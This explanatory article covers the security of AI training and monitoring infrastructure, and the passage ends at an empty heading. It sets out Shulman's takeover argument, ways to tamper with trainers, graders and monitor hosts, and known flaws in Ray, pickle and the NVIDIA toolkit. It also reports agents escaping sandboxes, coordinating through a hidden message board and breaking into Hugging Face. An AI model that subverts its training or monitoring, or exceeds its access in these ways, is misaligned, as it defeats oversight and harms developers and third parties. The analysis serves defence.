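# Cybersecurity of AI training and monitoring infrastructure

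## Why control over an AI depends on the security of its computers

Companies that build large AI models use software to correct and supervise them. Some programs adjust a model during training, some score its work, and some monitor what it does and alert staff when its behaviour looks wrong. These programs run on servers in data centres, which have the usual weaknesses, such as bugs, leaked passwords and permissions wider than the job requires. The cybersecurity of AI training and monitoring infrastructure is the effort to protect these programs and machines, so that corrections reach the model and reports about it are true. Most of its concepts come from computer security, a field that has worked on related problems since the early 1970s. The attacker may be an outsider or a dishonest employee, as elsewhere in computer security, but it may also be the supervised model itself, which already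 runs on these machines.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, set out the reason for concern in June 2023, in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Patel had asked how AI systems with aims of their own could, concretely, take power from people. Shulman placed the decisive moment early, well before any robots or weapons. An AI that pilots armed robots has by then done many things that its developers would have penalised in training, so their attempts to direct it must have broken down at some earlier point. His reasoning runs in five steps:

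1. Every means of correcting or inspecting an AI is software on a computer. This covers the programs that change the model in response to data or human ratings, and the tools that examine its internals.
2. While that software works, openly hostile acts lead to a penalty in training, or someone stops them.
3. A takeover therefore requires that these controls fail first.
4. A capable enough AI could bring about the failure itself, either by breaking into the servers on which it runs or by leaving flaws in code that its developers ask it to write.
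5. The developers may not notice, because what they know about the AI reaches them through the same machines.

Shulman compared the result to a Potemkin village. The reports are favorable and the model seems well trained, so companies and governments keep expanding its abilities even though they have already lost control of it.

The claim that control over an AI runs on computers is nearly true by definition. The claim that a model could break into its own developer's systems is empirical. It gained support in July 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a takeover requires an earlier security failure, because control can also break down on machines that nobody has attacked.

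### How developers correct and watch a model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with fixed instructions for combining them with an input to produce an output. Developers do not write the weights by hand. They start from random values and let a program improve them. The program gives the model an example, measures how far the output falls short (the loss), and works out for each weight how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. That rate of change is the gradient. One change to the weights on this basis is a weight update, and for a single weight the rule is

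new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that fixes the size of the step. With an old weight of 0.80, a gradient of 0.50 and a learning rate of 0.10, the new weight is 0.75. The gradient was positive, so a higher weight would have made the loss worse, and the rule lowers it. The software and machines that compute and apply these updates form the trainer, which repeats the step a great many times over billions of weights.

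The rule that updates a model's weights during training has no built-in protection against tampering. Setting the learning rate to zero would leave the weights unchanged, and changing the minus sign to a plus would move them in the opposite direction from the one intended. Neither change would necessarily crash the program. Staff would notice the problem from the loss curve, but the same cluster of machines produces that curve, so an attacker who could alter the rule might also be able to falsify the curve.

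Later in training, developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. A recorded attempt is called a rollout. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, gives each rollout a score, called the reward. In a simple version, the trainer subtracts the average reward of similar rollouts from this rollout's reward, then makes the behaviour more or less likely in proportion to the difference. Suppose the average is 0.5 and a model that was asked to fix a program instead deletes the tests the program was meant to pass. A grader that works correctly gives 0, so the difference is −0.5 and training discourages deleting tests. If someone changes that one number in the database to 1, the difference becomes +0.5 and training encourages it, even though the trainer is working correctly.

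Developers have no scoring program for many desirable qualities, such as honesty or tact, so they ask people to compare outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and use it to score far more outputs than people could read. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that this method relies on raters who recognise good performance and on reward models that represent the raters' preferences faithfully. Some developers replace part of the human judgement with that of another AI that applies written principles. In both cases, the judgements pass through several databases and programs before they affect the weights of the AI being trained. This chain is called the human feedback pipeline.

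Monitoring a model is separate from correcting it. A monitor checks the model's actions, written reasoning or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) and raises an alert if something looks suspicious. Researchers also use interpretability tools to examine weights or activations and learn what the model represents or intends. In one method, they give the model material related to a concept such as honesty, look for a pattern of activations that accompanies the concept, and then use that pattern to read or steer the model. Shulman hoped that such work might one day yield a lie detector for AI. The detector would also be a program with a settings file, and its output would have to reach someone unaltered.

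### What it means to secure these machines

Public discussion of AI security has focused mostly on theft. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that whoever steals an AI's weights has the AI without paying for its training, and can then retrain it to remove any restraints its makers built in. Karnofsky could think of almost no way for the future to go well if this theft happens. He is concerned with confidentiality, which means keeping data from people who have no right to it, while Shulman is concerned with integrity, which means keeping data and programs free of unauthorized changes.

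A system can be secure against theft of its weights but not against tampering with its training, or the reverse. A spy may copy the weights while the original model goes on training as its developers intend. Someone may also rewrite the grader inside the developer's data centre without the weights ever leaving it. Limiting how much data can leave the building helps a great deal against theft but does little to prevent this kind of tampering.

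Whether an intruder can rewrite the grader depends on privilege, meaning what the system permits a user or program to do. An ordinary account on a shared machine may read some files and change a few, while an administrator may change nearly everything, including the logs of administrators' actions. In a large cluster, the highest privilege lies in the control plane, the administrative layer that decides what runs and with which permissions and network access. AI models already have considerable privilege. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), agents that developers use internally may have access to model weights and safety evaluation pipelines, may be able to launch training runs, and may work with fewer guardrails than public products. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe that such agents combine the broad access of an employee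 with the scale of an outside attack, while most security practice assumes one or the other. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies. They disclose this interest, and RAND put the paper through independent review because of it.

Attacks by authorised users are an old problem in computer security. In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and it commissioned a panel to find out how. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, explained that the usual defences would fail because they put a barrier around the machine and all its users. A malicious user would already be inside the barrier, with permission to run programs, and could "simply modify an operating system to by-pass or suspend security controls". An AI model that did the same would be carrying out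 something very close to the fourth of Shulman's steps.

Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a single gate through which every attempt by one program to use another program, a file or a device must pass. The gate compares each attempt with a table. The rows list those who act, the columns list the things they act upon, and each cell holds the permissions, such as read, write or execute. In a training cluster, one row might belong to the sandbox, the isolated environment in which a model's code runs. It would show permission to write in the column for a scratch folder and nothing in the column for the grader. (Despite the name, a reference monitor checks permissions and does not look for suspicious behaviour, as the monitors of an AI model do.) Anderson made three demands of any working version:

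- It must always be invoked. If designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves meet the other demands.
- It must be tamperproof, since an attacker who can change the gate can also change its decisions.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for calling the system secure.

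He applied these tests to a Honeywell operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Even if the operating system itself counted as the gate, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and attackers had already broken it in exercises.

Engineers later adopted the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" is a warning here, because the guarantee fails if any of these parts fails. For the guarantee that the trainer applies only the corrections its developers chose, the trusted computing base includes the trainer and the grader, the operating systems beneath them, the control plane, the administrators' accounts, and the compilers that turned source code into running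 programs. Anderson also listed compilers, and wanted them certified free of hidden entrances or their output independently checked. The trusted software on a modern cluster is too large by his standard. The Linux kernel alone, which most such machines run, has tens of millions of lines of code.

A developer also cannot prove that a system is secure by hiring people to attack it. Anderson noted that the "tiger teams" of his day had broken into every system they tried. Even if a team had failed, the system's security would have remained unknown, because the result depends on the team's skill.

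### Four monitors on one host

Developers usually combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If four monitors each miss 10% of bad acts and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss the same act is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Now suppose all four run on a single host, and that the host has a 2% chance of being in an attacker's hands when the act takes place. An attacker who controls the host can silence everything on it. The chance that the act passes unreported is then the chance of compromise plus the chance that the host is sound and all four monitors miss anyway:

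0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.020098, or about 2.01%

This is roughly 200 times the first figure, and nearly all of it comes from the host. The host is a chokepoint, a single component whose failure causes the many safeguards that depend on it to fail too. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real laboratory. They are still useful for comparing arrangements, since the same formula shows how much an improvement would help.

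| Arrangement (each monitor misses 10%) | Chance that a bad act passes unreported |
|---|---|
| Four monitors, host never compromised | 0.01% |
| Four monitors on one host, 2% chance of compromise | 2.01% |
| Five monitors on the same host | 2.00% |
| Four monitors on one host, 1% chance of compromise | 1.01% |
| Two monitors on each of two hosts, 2% chance for each host | 0.09% |
| One monitor on each of four hosts, 2% chance for each host | 0.02% |

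A fifth monitor adds almost no protection here, while a safer host or a second host adds a lot. The figures in the rows with several hosts apply only if the hosts are compromised independently. If one control plane administers all of them, an attacker who compromises it gains control of every host, and the figure rises back towards the probability of that one compromise.

Dung and Mai illustrate the general problem with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai are discussing alignment methods, which try to make a model's aims match its developers', rather than servers. A shared host is another cause of correlation, and probably an easier one to find, since an engineer can look up which programs run where. The monitors' own failures may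 also be correlated. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI reviewers trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots. If so, the 0.01% estimate was too optimistic from the start.

The example also favors the defender by assuming that break-ins and bad acts are independent, so that the host is compromised during only 2% of the bad acts. An AI that planned ahead would compromise the host first and misbehave afterwards, and none of its bad acts would be reported. Against such an AI, the four monitors are useful only if they catch the break-in while they still work.

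### Escape, shutdown and training that fails by itself

In a scenario described by Shulman, an AI takes over the servers it is supposed to be running on and stays there, rather than copying its weights to a hidden computer elsewhere, as is commonly imagined. There are only so many giant server farms, and they are easy to identify, so a model that fled would have few places to go. A model that stays and looks obedient continues to receive electricity, new chips and maintenance from people who believe the project is going well. The absence of any theft of weights is therefore weak evidence that the AI is still under control.

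People can still cut the power. Shulman accepted that the servers "could still be physically destroyed", at least until the AI has infrastructure that does not depend on humans, or has control of human society. Physical shutdown is therefore a real safeguard that software cannot remove, but it works only if somebody decides to use it. In this scenario, the logs, dashboards and test results all give that person reasons to leave the machines running, so the safeguard depends on the best source of information that the compromised machines cannot alter. Shulman added that even governments that knew about the problem might hesitate if the AI could credibly threaten mass casualties in return.

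Delay makes the position worse, because models now help write the software on which their successors will run. Shulman expected that systems designed by subverted AIs would be vulnerable "from the bottom up". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by reviewers from Arcadia Impact, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, raises a similar concern. It reviews Google DeepMind's public argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to do severe harm by covert means. The reviewers saw a circularity in the surrounding practice, since AI helps build and evaluate the systems meant to constrain AI. They also remarked that a gap in logging is by definition invisible to the logging system. They arrived at their scenario by brainstorming, did not claim to have seen it happen, and rated its plausibility as low to moderate and rising.

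The argument holds up to this point, but the step from "control failed earlier" to "security failed earlier" is weak, because training can go wrong on computers that no one has tampered with. A developer may specify a bad reward, and the model may then earn high scores in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. (Security does matter in a special case called reward tampering, which means altering the system that computes or records the reward.) A model may also behave well only in the conditions under which people check it. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which the trainer applied every update correctly, yet the standard methods of safety training, even in combination, could fail to remove a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

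People may also simply give control away. The reviewers of DeepMind's case describe how an ordinary office team could let a model review code, then give it more work and check it less as it does well, until nobody understands the system well enough to tell when it has gone wrong. They think this could happen even with a fully aligned model. Where robust oversight is missing, they rate it highly plausible, much more so than deliberate sabotage.

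Security is therefore not enough to control an AI. Secure computers ensure that the model receives the correction its developers chose, but the developers may have chosen badly. Such mistakes make security more important, because developers who discover a bad reward can fix it only if the training software still follows their instructions. Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. He didn't put it higher partly because a misaligned AI is in a difficult position while humans control the servers. It has to produce work that its evaluators rate highly every time, including plans for suppressing a robot rebellion if they ask for them, while they can run experiments on it, look inside it and retrain it. He called this a second chance for humans who had failed to align their systems at the first attempt, and it lasts as long as they control the machines.

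### Whether a well-aligned model would need guarding

One objection is that security is unnecessary because a well-aligned model would not try to attack its own servers, so the effort should go to alignment instead. This objection depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss, but it has some merit. A model that does not look for weaknesses is safer than one that looks and fails, and no realistic amount of engineering will remove every weakness from a cluster.

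Relying on an AI's alignment instead of computer security assumes that good intentions hold in every copy of a model and under the pressure of a task. The 2026 intrusion at OpenAI casts doubt on this. Some agents refused to take part, and one described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical", but *Deviant Machines* (2026) also records agents that joined in although they had stated in their own reasoning that the activity was out of scope. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If that is right, agents obtained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud without any hostile aim. Alignment would then have to mean more than intending no harm, because a model would also need to respect a boundary that prevents it from finishing a task.

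It also assumes that no person is steering the model. Gekker and colleagues list insiders, criminal groups and states among those who might direct an agent against the infrastructure that hosts it. A model may do damage by loyally following a forged instruction.

An AI can also cause damage by accident, whatever its character. A review of DeepMind's safety case gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software deployment in August 2012 sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The deployment had privileged access to the live system, and the ordinary checks on that access failed. An AI that changes training code all day has similar access.

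The hardest assumption to defend is that the developer knows the model is well aligned. The evidence for alignment consists of test scores, monitor alerts, interpretability results and the history of a training run, all stored on the developer's computers. These records could look the same even if someone had altered the grader during training or the evaluation afterwards. Citing a model's alignment as a reason to worry less about the servers is therefore circular, because the developer relied on those servers to establish that the model was aligned.

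## The machines of a training run and their known weaknesses

Developers increasingly train models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. This agentic reinforcement learning needs many machines besides the trainer. OpenAI described its sandboxes and the services around them in an August 2026 technical report, written after agents had escaped from their test environment. The other stages below follow the usual design of such systems, and details differ between developers.

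### One training step

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing broken programs. The scheduler, a program that assigns work to machines, picks 128 broken programs and schedules eight attempts at each, for a total of 1,024 attempts, or rollouts. These go to inference servers, which hold a copy of the current weights and run the model without changing it. The model writes a command, such as one to run the program's tests. The inference server passes the command to a sandbox, which executes it and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes its next command. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times in a long task.

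OpenAI's sandboxes came from an internal "container-as-a-service", used for both training and evaluation. A container packages a program with the files it needs. It looks like a separate computer from the inside, but it normally shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers on the machine. The service opened an isolated container for each run and gave the agent a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, with rules that varied by task. Some tasks were meant to run without internet access.

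Other tasks needed software packages or web pages. For packages, OpenAI used a commercial product called Artifactory to run a mirror, an internal server that fetches public software and keeps copies. For web pages, some tasks could use a web cache, which fetched internet content under central rules. Both services reduce the sandboxes' direct contact with the internet, but each has to accept requests from the sandboxes and connect to outside sites, so a flaw in either can let code in a sandbox reach the internet.

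When an attempt ends, the grader checks the result, perhaps by running hidden tests on the repaired program, and sends a score to the reward store. This database pairs each rollout with its reward. The trainer reads the batch, compares each reward with the average for the eight attempts at the same task, and computes a weight update. It then broadcasts the new weights to the inference servers, so the next rollouts come from the updated model. For a model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each, every full broadcast sends two terabytes to each copy of the model, so an alarm for unusually large transfers would be of little use on that link.

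The trainer also saves a checkpoint from time to time so that training can resume after a crash. Throughout the step, a log stream carries commands, outputs and machine events to the monitors.

| Component | What it can read | What it can write | What an intruder who held it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Task list, state of the machines | Which jobs run, where, and with what access | Start its own jobs, or give a sandbox wider access |
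| Inference servers | Current weights, tasks, tool output | Rollouts | The recorded text of a rollout, or the model that produces it |
| Sandbox | Task files, installed packages | Its own files, output to the inference server | The result that the grader will examine |
| Package mirror and web cache | Outside sites, requests from sandboxes | Packages and pages that sandboxes receive | The software inside many sandboxes at once, and the route to the internet |
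| Grader | Finished work, hidden tests or answers | Scores | Which behaviour earns reward |
| Reward store | Rollouts and scores | The records that the trainer receives | Single rewards, after honest grading |
| Trainer | Weights, rollouts, rewards | New weights, checkpoints, training curves | The model itself, and the curves that describe its training |
| Weight broadcast | New weights | The copies on inference servers | Which version of the model acts in the next step |
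| Checkpoint store | Saved weights | The files from which training resumes | The starting point of later training, or the model that the developer releases |
| Log stream | Commands, outputs, machine events | The records that monitors receive | The evidence that staff and monitors see |

These are typical permissions, and a careful developer would narrow many of them. The mirror deserves particular attention because it supplies software to a large number of sandboxes, even though it never handles weights or rewards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's store, although the company found no evidence that any machine ran the substitute.

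### Why tool use changes the risk

Earlier language models learned mostly by predicting each next word in text that the developer had collected in advance. The trainer compared the model's predicted probabilities with the actual next word, then discarded them. No machine executed the model's output, so the model had no means of acting during training, though an outsider could still attack the cluster or plant harmful text in the data.

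In agentic training, the model outputs commands that a computer runs. The developer cannot put that computer on an isolated network, because its results must return to the trainer through the inference server and the grader. The sandboxes where the commands run also tend to share a scheduler, a package mirror and credentials with other jobs. The container and the network rules must therefore withstand code written by the model in training, which was not necessary when models were trained only on existing text.

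Sandboxes also have to contain the model a very large number of times. At 1,024 rollouts per step, a run of 1,000 steps opens about a million sandboxes. If, hypothetically, one in 100,000 has a faulty setting that lets the model reach something it should not, the model will encounter about ten of them. OpenAI reports that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the size of its runs make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

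A security lapse during training can also change the model's weights, an effect that has no counterpart in an ordinary intrusion. If the model finishes a task by going around a boundary and the grader checks only whether the task is finished, training makes that behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased during one run that contributed to the model behind most of the July intrusion.

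### Ray and the missing password

Public reports of weaknesses in this software mostly concern ordinary criminals. Security staff identify known flaws by their CVE numbers in a public catalogue and score their severity from 0 to 10. CVE-2023-48022, one of the best documented, scored 9.8. It affects Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work, including training, over many machines. Anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard over the network could submit a job and have Ray run it without a password.

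In late 2023, researchers reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, on the grounds that Ray exists to run the code people send it. The disputed flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2023-48022*, still includes the company's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. Because many scanning tools skip disputed entries, security teams did not learn that they were at risk.

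Oligo Security, a firm that sells protection for running software, announced in March 2024 that attackers had been using the flaw for at least seven months. It named the campaign ShadowRay and reported thousands of compromised servers in hundreds of clusters. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors hit. The intruders had access to working AI systems, database passwords and keys to accounts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Oligo warned that such access would let an attacker steal models or corrupt them during training. It mostly observed attackers stealing credentials and using the servers' computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The campaign is evidence that outsiders controlled machines from which they could have altered a model, but not that they did so.

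In *ShadowRay 2.0*, a November 2025 Oligo report, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a second campaign by different attackers, possibly active since September 2024. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. These were exposed machines, not confirmed victims, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The new attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to spread through each cluster. On some machines, Ray's dashboard showed no use of the graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, while a hidden mining program was using them.

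Anyscale released a partial remedy, Ray 2.52.0, on 26 November 2025, eight days after that report. It lets an operator require a secret token from anyone who submits work. It also fixed a separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, through which a malicious web page could run commands on the computer of a developer who had Ray open. On 17 August 2026 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added that flaw to its list of those under active attack and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Anyscale's response, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), confirmed that upgrading removes the flaw but that token authentication was still optional, so a fully updated cluster could still accept jobs without a password. The company was working to make token authentication the default.

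### Messages and model files that can run code

Programs on different machines exchange data by converting it to bytes and rebuilding it at the other end. The rebuilding is called deserialisation. Python, the language used for most AI research, has a standard tool called pickle that handles both steps. A pickled object is a set of instructions for rebuilding something, and those instructions can include calls to other functions on the machine. Opening a pickle from a stranger therefore lets the stranger run a program on that machine. This is dangerous on a network connection that accepts messages from anyone, though it does little harm between two trusted programs on one computer.

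Oligo Security found such a connection in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and then found nearly the same code in other inference engines, the programs that run models on inference servers. Developers had copied files from one project to another. In SGLang, for example, the vulnerable file opened with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and published the full account in November 2025, with the following responses.

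| Inference engine | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024: replaced pickle with a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | May 2025: replaced the vulnerable engine with a safe default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025: added a cryptographic check on messages |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025: replaced pickle with a format that holds only data |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
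| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | No fix |

A data-only format is a stronger remedy than a check on messages, because it cannot carry a program, while the check works only if the key stays secret. Assessments of the flaw's severity also differed, and The Hacker News (2025) gives two scores for the one in Llama Stack, 6.3 and 9.3. Oligo found thousands of connections of the relevant type open to the internet, some clearly on working inference servers, but reported no attack through them.

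For a training run, the copying of code between engines matters more than any single flaw. A developer might run two inference engines so that a fault in one does not affect the other. If both contain the same vulnerable file, one attack works on both, and calculations that assume independent hosts no longer apply. Deserialisation flaws are also not limited to pickle, since agents exploited one in a different programming language in OpenAI's package mirror in July 2026.

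Stored files are also a danger. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, traditionally saves checkpoints with pickle, a format that can run code when a file is loaded. An attacker who replaces a checkpoint can therefore run code with the privileges of whatever machine loads it, which in a training run may be the trainer. The Hugging Face keys stolen in the ShadowRay campaign were worrying because some allowed their holder to overwrite published models, which other organisations would then download.

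Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to close this route. A safetensors file begins with a short index that gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The file contains no code to run, so a program that loads it only copies numbers into memory. Since 2025, PyTorch has also restricted by default what a pickled checkpoint can do when a program loads it.

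Safetensors does not stop someone with permission to write to the checkpoint store from changing the weights, and the altered file will load without an error. To detect the change, a developer needs a digital signature or cryptographic hash of the file, kept where the intruder cannot change it. Some published models also come with their own Python code, which the format does not check. A checkpoint saved in the middle of training contains more than weights, such as the trainer's running averages and settings, which a developer may store in some other format.

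### The software between containers and GPUs

A container needs help from its host machine to use a GPU. On most clusters, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides this help, and part of the toolkit runs on the host with high privileges while a container starts. A flaw in that part can let an attacker who controls one container take over the whole machine.

Researchers have found such mistakes repeatedly. Wiz, a cloud security company, found one, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024, and later described a way around the fix, tracked as CVE-2025-23359. The Hacker News (2025) reports severity scores of 9.0 and 8.3 for the two flaws, either of which could have given an attacker control of the host. Wiz presented another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, it also scored 9.0 and affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. NVIDIA published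 a security bulletin in July 2025 and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another flaw, in versions up to 1.19.0, that might let an attacker run code, gain privileges and tamper with data. Version 1.19.1 fixed it. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5 and listed no known exploitation when the entry appeared on 1 July. This was the component's fourth serious flaw in 22 months. All four have fixes, but systems were exposed in the weeks between discovery and release, and they remain exposed until their operators install the fixes.

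A model in a sandbox might not have been able to use these flaws. Many coding tasks need no GPU, so their containers don't need the toolkit. The July 2025 attack also had to be built into the container image, the template from which a container starts, and a model normally works in a container that somebody else has prepared. The flaw matters if a model can influence which images the cluster runs, or if a developer builds images from public material that an attacker has altered. Wiz concluded more generally that containers are not a strong barrier and that nobody should rely on them alone.

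### Whether frontier developers are better protected

The confirmed victims in the Ray campaigns had left an administrative service open to the internet, against its developers' instructions. A large AI company with its own security staff presumably does not do this. It can put Ray behind a firewall, rewrite an inference engine and install NVIDIA's updates the day they are released. On this view, the record shows careless installations and has little bearing on the machines that train the most capable models.

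Oligo found the 230,000 exposed servers by searching the internet. Such a search cannot detect a cluster behind a firewall, so the count doesn't show whether the clusters inside a frontier laboratory are secure. Lists of users don't help much either. Oligo cites Anyscale's statement that OpenAI uses Ray, and SGLang's own page lists xAI among its adopters, but neither source gives the version, the configuration or the part of the company that uses the software.

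The argument is much weaker as a claim about safety, because a firewall protects only against people outside it. Saglam points out that every host inside Ray's network boundary is, in effect, authorised to submit work to the cluster. If the sandboxes are inside that boundary, so is the code that a model writes, and it has the same authorisation. Anderson identified this weakness in such barriers in 1972. For the toolkit flaw of July 2025, Wiz told customers to ignore internet exposure when deciding what to patch first, because an affected machine need not be public.

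One frontier developer, OpenAI, has also had a publicly known failure of its defences. According to its account of July 2026, it had isolated containers, central network rules and a monitoring tool, but its agents got through using previously unknown flaws in the package mirror and, on one machine, a kernel flaw that was already public. No open dashboard appears in the account, nor do any of the flaws in Ray, the inference engines or the NVIDIA toolkit. The agents were also unusually persistent, and OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. The incident therefore does not show that frontier developers neglect the software described here, but it does refute the assumption that a professionally run cluster is out of a model's reach.

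Public evidence can show which versions of a program had a flaw, when a fix appeared and whether attackers exploited the flaw. It doesn't reveal how long a given laboratory takes to install a fix, which of its internal services accept requests without a password, or how many steps an attacker would need to get from its sandboxes to its trainer. The lack of reported break-ins at other laboratories is weak evidence that none occurred, because some victims of the first Ray campaign didn't notice for at least seven months. An outside assessor could learn much more by scanning a cluster from inside one of its sandboxes, where the model's code runs, and publishing how many services responded.

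## How agents reached OpenAI's research cluster in 2026

Much of the public evidence about how far a model can get from inside a sandbox comes from OpenAI. Between April and July 2026, agents running on several OpenAI models misused a shared package service, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though nobody had instructed them to do so. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day.

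METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, but not the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI's cluster. The account of those events relies on the company's own statements, although it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

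### Notes left in a package service

The incident began in Artifactory, the mirror from which sandboxes fetched software packages. The agents shared a login for it. The earliest file that OpenAI could trace to an agent dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. Its sandbox had no internet access, so the task was impossible to complete as set, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but left a file behind.

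Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not download, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. Agents that found such notes added their own, and they began using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation from one another, but the shared login let them write files as well as fetch them, so they could communicate without exploiting any flaw.

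Agents got through the barrier to the internet on 26 May by using a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact outside sites for them, relying partly on information from the message board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated job with limited web access found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to write files to that site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July attack. At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but training continued. The model responsible for most of the July attack therefore learned in an environment where both barriers had already failed and where some of its probing earned reward.

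### An alert and a restart

In late June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To succeed, an agent must retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, from the machine that runs the program. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber work, so that it could measure the models' full ability. On 26 June, agents in this test found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory that gave their shared login administrator rights. They created their own accounts, and by 29 June they could run code on the service.

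OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, after agents scanned the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July.

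The next day, investigators found an unauthorised account and add-on programs that could run commands. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' logins and blocked the route they had used. It then built a fresh copy, which also erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' cooperation meant. The on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. The repair therefore dealt only with flaws and permissions in one service, and nobody addressed the agents' habit of sharing what they found.

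Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC that evening. According to OpenAI, agents first regained internet access about three hours later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They had found a different flaw in the same service.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board, and others soon found it. METR estimates that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public with more safeguards.

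On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, and one of them got past OpenAI's controls on outgoing traffic. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day, agents used such logins and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from one container to administrator access in several of Hugging Face's clusters.

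According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. One agent also altered a private source repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change was never released. Hugging Face reported limited effects on its customers. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

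Defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Many agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI did not yet know that the attack had come from its own tests, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

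### Control of the research cluster

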